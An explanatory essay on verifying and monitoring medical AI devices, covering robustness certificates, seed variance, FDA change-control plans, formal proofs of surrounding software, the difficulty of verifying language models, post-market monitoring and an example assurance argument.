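Repeating the proof for each image takes much more computing time. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) allowed α,β-CROWN up to five minutes per image of only 28 by 28 pixels, on a quarter of an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. If every slice of a 300-slice CT scan took five minutes, one patient's scan would take 25 hours, and a hospital with 100 scans a day would need about 26 of these GPUs running continuously. Full-size slices would take longer, and the proofs might not finish.

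Randomised smoothing needs less computation. If the network takes 10 milliseconds per run, running it on 688 noisy copies of each slice takes about 7 seconds per slice and 34 minutes per scan, and the work can be split across several GPUs.

Even if a check of this kind were practical to run, it would miss the failures described above, because a network can give wrong outputs on images from a new scanner and still pass a stability test.

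Simple monitors offer more protection for the money. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recommend small programs that run beside the device and immediately report when the device violates a proved property or an assumption behind the proof. For the vancomycin controller, a monitor could check that 12 hours have passed since the last dose and that every input lies within the verified range. For the cancer detector, it could read the scanner model, slice thickness and reconstruction setting from the file and reject any untested combination.

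### Ten networks with nearly the same accuracy

A certificate applies to only one set of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so training the same network twice on the same data produces two different sets of weights. Le and Cao measured how much this affects certified robustness.

They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They stopped training each network at 99.4% accuracy, then tried to certify its answers on the same 100 images. They repeated the experiment with networks trained to recognise frost in photographs of the Martian surface, this time with a target accuracy of 84%. The standard deviation in accuracy between networks was only 0.057 percentage points for digits and 0.198 for Mars.

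| Images | ε | Average certified robustness | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

For digits, the best and worst networks differed by as much as 83 points, but a developer could not have distinguished them by accuracy alone.

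The figure of 28.9 points is less alarming than it sounds, though, because the networks may differ only slightly in how much change they tolerate. The average falls by 59 points as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, so a network that tolerates just 0.001 more than another will certify about 30 more images out of 100. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that 0.001 is a quarter of one grey level. Some of the variation may also come from differences in verification time, since an image that timed out counted as uncertified. A developer can avoid being misled by reporting certified robustness at several radii rather than just one.

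The study tested only ten networks per task, all of one design, and used no medical images. But the mechanism should also apply to medical networks, because ordinary training rewards correct answers and does not control how close each answer is to changing.

Le and Cao object to training ten networks and keeping the most robust, because this treats the random seed as a setting to tune and the chosen network may do worse on other images. They split their 100 images into halves and compared the networks' results on each. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for Mars. At the radius that gave 0.31, the Mars networks differed by only about 6 points, so there was little difference between them to reproduce. Choosing the best network is still reasonable for a medical device, since the certificate applies to the specific network that will be used on patients. The developer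 should choose it on one set of images and report its certified robustness on another.

### Retraining under a plan approved in advance

Retraining on new data changes the weights at least as much as changing the seed, so an update can improve accuracy but reduce robustness. This matters most for updates that FDA has approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can use its original submission to describe future changes and how it will make and test them. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new submission each time.

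The plan must describe how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original shows whether small losses have added up. If each update lowers the share of scans certified by 2 percentage points, each step may look acceptable, but the total loss after five updates is 10 points. FDA also expects the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria beforehand and to withhold an update that fails them, unless the failure is found to be unrelated to the plan.

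These criteria protect robustness only if the manufacturer includes a criterion for it. A sensible one might require that a retrained network's certified robustness on 500 unseen scans be no more than 3 points below the original's. If robustness varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, as in most of the Mars results, about three in ten retrained networks would fail by chance, even if the original was only average. The manufacturer should therefore plan for several training runs per update. It should also repeat the tests for shortcuts, since a retrained network can learn a new one from new data.

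The FDA will consider plans in which different hospitals receive different versions. If 20 hospitals each had their own version, updated four times a year, the manufacturer would have to certify 80 networks a year. Verifying one network on 500 scans, at up to five minutes per scan, would take at most 42 hours, so one machine could verify all 80 in under five months. Verification before release is therefore much more practical than verification at the bedside, although full-size images may take longer.

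Part of a proof can remain valid after a model is updated. Malhotra and colleagues point out that engineers who change ordinary software have to redo only the proofs that the change breaks. After retraining a network, they have to redo every proof about the network itself. In the vancomycin example, however, the Rocq proof about the patient would still hold, and they would need to repeat only the Marabou check.

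### Faults in the software around the model

A verified network can still fail if the surrounding software gives it the wrong numbers or misfiles its results. CT scanners store each pixel as an integer, which software converts to Hounsfield units by multiplying by a slope and adding an intercept, often −1,024. If the software omits that intercept, water appears as 1,024 HU instead of 0 and most of the body turns white. Units can also be confused. A glucose reading of 5.5 mmol/L is normal (99 mg/dL), but an insulin system that reads it as 5.5 mg/dL will stop the insulin. The software may also attach a correct scan result to another patient's record. The heatmap would still look normal, because it explains the network's analysis of the scan, which was correct.

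These faults differ from a missed tumour in one important respect, which is that engineers can write down what correct behaviour means. Malhotra and colleagues describe how to use this for artificial organs such as heart pumps. Each unit of code gets a contract that states what it needs and what it promises. For the CT conversion, the contract could be:

- Needs: a stored value from 0 to 4,095, and the slope and intercept from the same file.
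- Promises: an output equal to slope × stored value + intercept.

A tool turns the code and the contract into logical statements, and a prover shows that they hold for every permitted value. Static analysis can also prove, without a contract, that the code never divides by zero or reads outside an array. Model checking checks every possible order of events. It could show that one patient's result never appears on another's record, even if a radiologist opens a second scan while the network is still working on the first.

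Formal verification has a long history in other industries. Developers used it on the control software of the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, and report no faults since. Malhotra and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that specialises in formal verification, have proposed a procedure but not tried it on a device. They acknowledge remaining gaps, including properties that nobody thought to specify and assumptions about the hardware.

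Proofs of ordinary software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude turned existing tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points to these libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work also found old bugs, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input.

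The result is useful to manufacturers because medical software depends on libraries like these to open and decompress scans. But the proofs cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a simulated version of Linux. They show that a decoder doesn't crash, but not that it returns the right brightness for every pixel.

The software that a proved program runs on can also fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a verified version of zlib, a common compression library. According to jmason.ie's summary of the same post (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the proved code. The testing did find two bugs outside the proofs, one of them in the runtime, the supporting software that every program written in Lean relies on.

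Better tools and AI-written proofs cannot supply the missing rule for a diagnosis. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article, Metz notes that someone must specify how an application should behave before an AI can prove that it does. The rule "never crash" applies to almost any program, and a test written years ago may already express it, but "shows a tumour" still has no definition in terms of pixels. A network could therefore miss a cancer even if an AI had proved that its code multiplies the weights and inputs exactly as the developer intended.

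### Why language models fit these methods poorly

Models that write radiology reports are harder to verify than classifiers. A classifier chooses from a short list of answers, so a verifier can check that no wrong answer scores highest. A 300-word report can be worded in far too many ways to list, many of them correct, and no formula separates the correct wordings from the rest.

The number of words changed in a sentence is also a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. Removing one word turns "no collapsed lung" into "collapsed lung", which should completely change the answer, while a long rewording may leave the meaning the same. A perturbation radius that counts words would therefore include sentences with opposite meanings.

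Model size is another obstacle to verification. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, has 400 billion parameters, about five million times as many as the largest transformer in the verifiers' competition. Many systems also generate text partly at random, so they can produce different reports from the same scan.

Sampling can still support narrow claims. A developer could generate 6,905 reports from one scan and check that none confuses left and right. If all pass, the chance that the next report from that scan confuses them is below 0.1%, with 99.9% confidence. The check requires a program that recognises the error reliably, and the result doesn't apply to the next patient. A more practical precaution is to have the model fill in a structured form, then use ordinary code that can be formally verified to compare the side, the units and the patient's name with the hospital's record.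 Clinicians would still have to check the medical content, which is one reason FDA is considering a competency assessment for generative devices.

Hospitals often use language models on another company's servers, where they cannot see which weights produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that proves that a particular model generated a particular reply. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 17 seconds, but generating replies with proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as normal. FlashProve could show that a hospital is using the model the manufacturer tested, but not that the model's reply is right. If the model is installed in the hospital, comparing a digital fingerprint of its file confirms that it is the tested model and takes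 almost no computing.

### Monitoring, and how long a failure can stay hidden

In its 2025 draft guidance, FDA accepts that testing before release may not completely control the risks of an AI device, because patients, diseases and data change. It suggests that manufacturers monitor the device's performance and possible causes of decline, such as a different mix of patients, missing or duplicated records, and changes in how people use the device. But most AI devices enter the market through the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to one already on sale, and FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that take this route.

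Some failures take a long time to detect. Suppose the cancer detector reads 1,000 scans a month, 20 of them with cancer, and its sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%. The hospital would need data from about 70 cancer cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which would take three and a half months. During that time the detector would miss about seven more cancers than it would have at 90% sensitivity. The real delay would be longer, because a missed cancer may not be discovered until months after the scan.

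A hospital can see immediately what share of scans the detector flags. If the detector normally flags 10% and a scanner upgrade raises this to 15%, the change should be obvious within a few weeks. But the drop in sensitivity would lower the share by only 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice. The hospital therefore needs to track patients' outcomes as well as the detector's outputs.

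Using a model may also affect how well clinicians work without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. If doctors did lose some of their skill, a hospital that switches off a faulty model may not return to its earlier performance.

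### An assurance argument for one device

An assurance argument sets out the claims that must be true for a device to be safe, the evidence for each claim, and the assumption that evidence depends on. Here is one, with invented numbers, for a cancer detector that gives radiologists a second opinion on CT scans.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The tested network receives correct pixel values, and its answer reaches the right patient's record | Proof of the conversion and record-matching code; fingerprint of the network file | Staff identified the patient correctly, and the scanner wrote correct settings into the file |
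| A permitted calibration error rarely changes the answer | Sampling certificates for 480 of 500 test scans, each based on 6,905 brightness shifts of up to 7 HU | Real calibration errors resemble uniform shifts |
| It detects cancer about equally well in women and men | Subgroup test with 700 cancers in each group | Biopsies and follow-up gave the correct diagnosis |
| It relies on the lesion, not on a shortcut | Visual audit, followed by edits to the scans and comparison with random patches | The auditors recognised every important shortcut |
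| Radiologists find more cancers with it | Clinical study with and without the device, including cases it gets wrong | Radiologists work the same way on a busy day |
| It keeps working | Weekly share of flagged scans, quarterly sensitivity | Outcomes reach the monitoring team, which can switch the device off |

Each certificate covers further random shifts of one test scan. The share of future patients' scans that would also pass is a statistical estimate. With 480 successes out of 500, it is between 94% and 97%, provided that those patients resemble the ones tested.

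The visual audit is the weakest evidence in the table because it cannot rule out a shortcut that nobody recognised. Tests at new hospitals may not reveal such a shortcut either.

The hospital can also use the assumptions to decide what to recheck when something changes. If it buys a new scanner, the proof of the conversion code still holds as long as the scanner writes its settings in the same way. But the certificates and subgroup results are based on images from other machines, so the hospital should run the detector on the new scanner's images without showing radiologists the output before relying on it. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the proof of the surrounding code still holds, but the certificates, subgroup test and visual audit must be repeated. The clinical study may also need repeating if the new version makes different mistakes, because radiologists will have learned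 when to distrust the old one.
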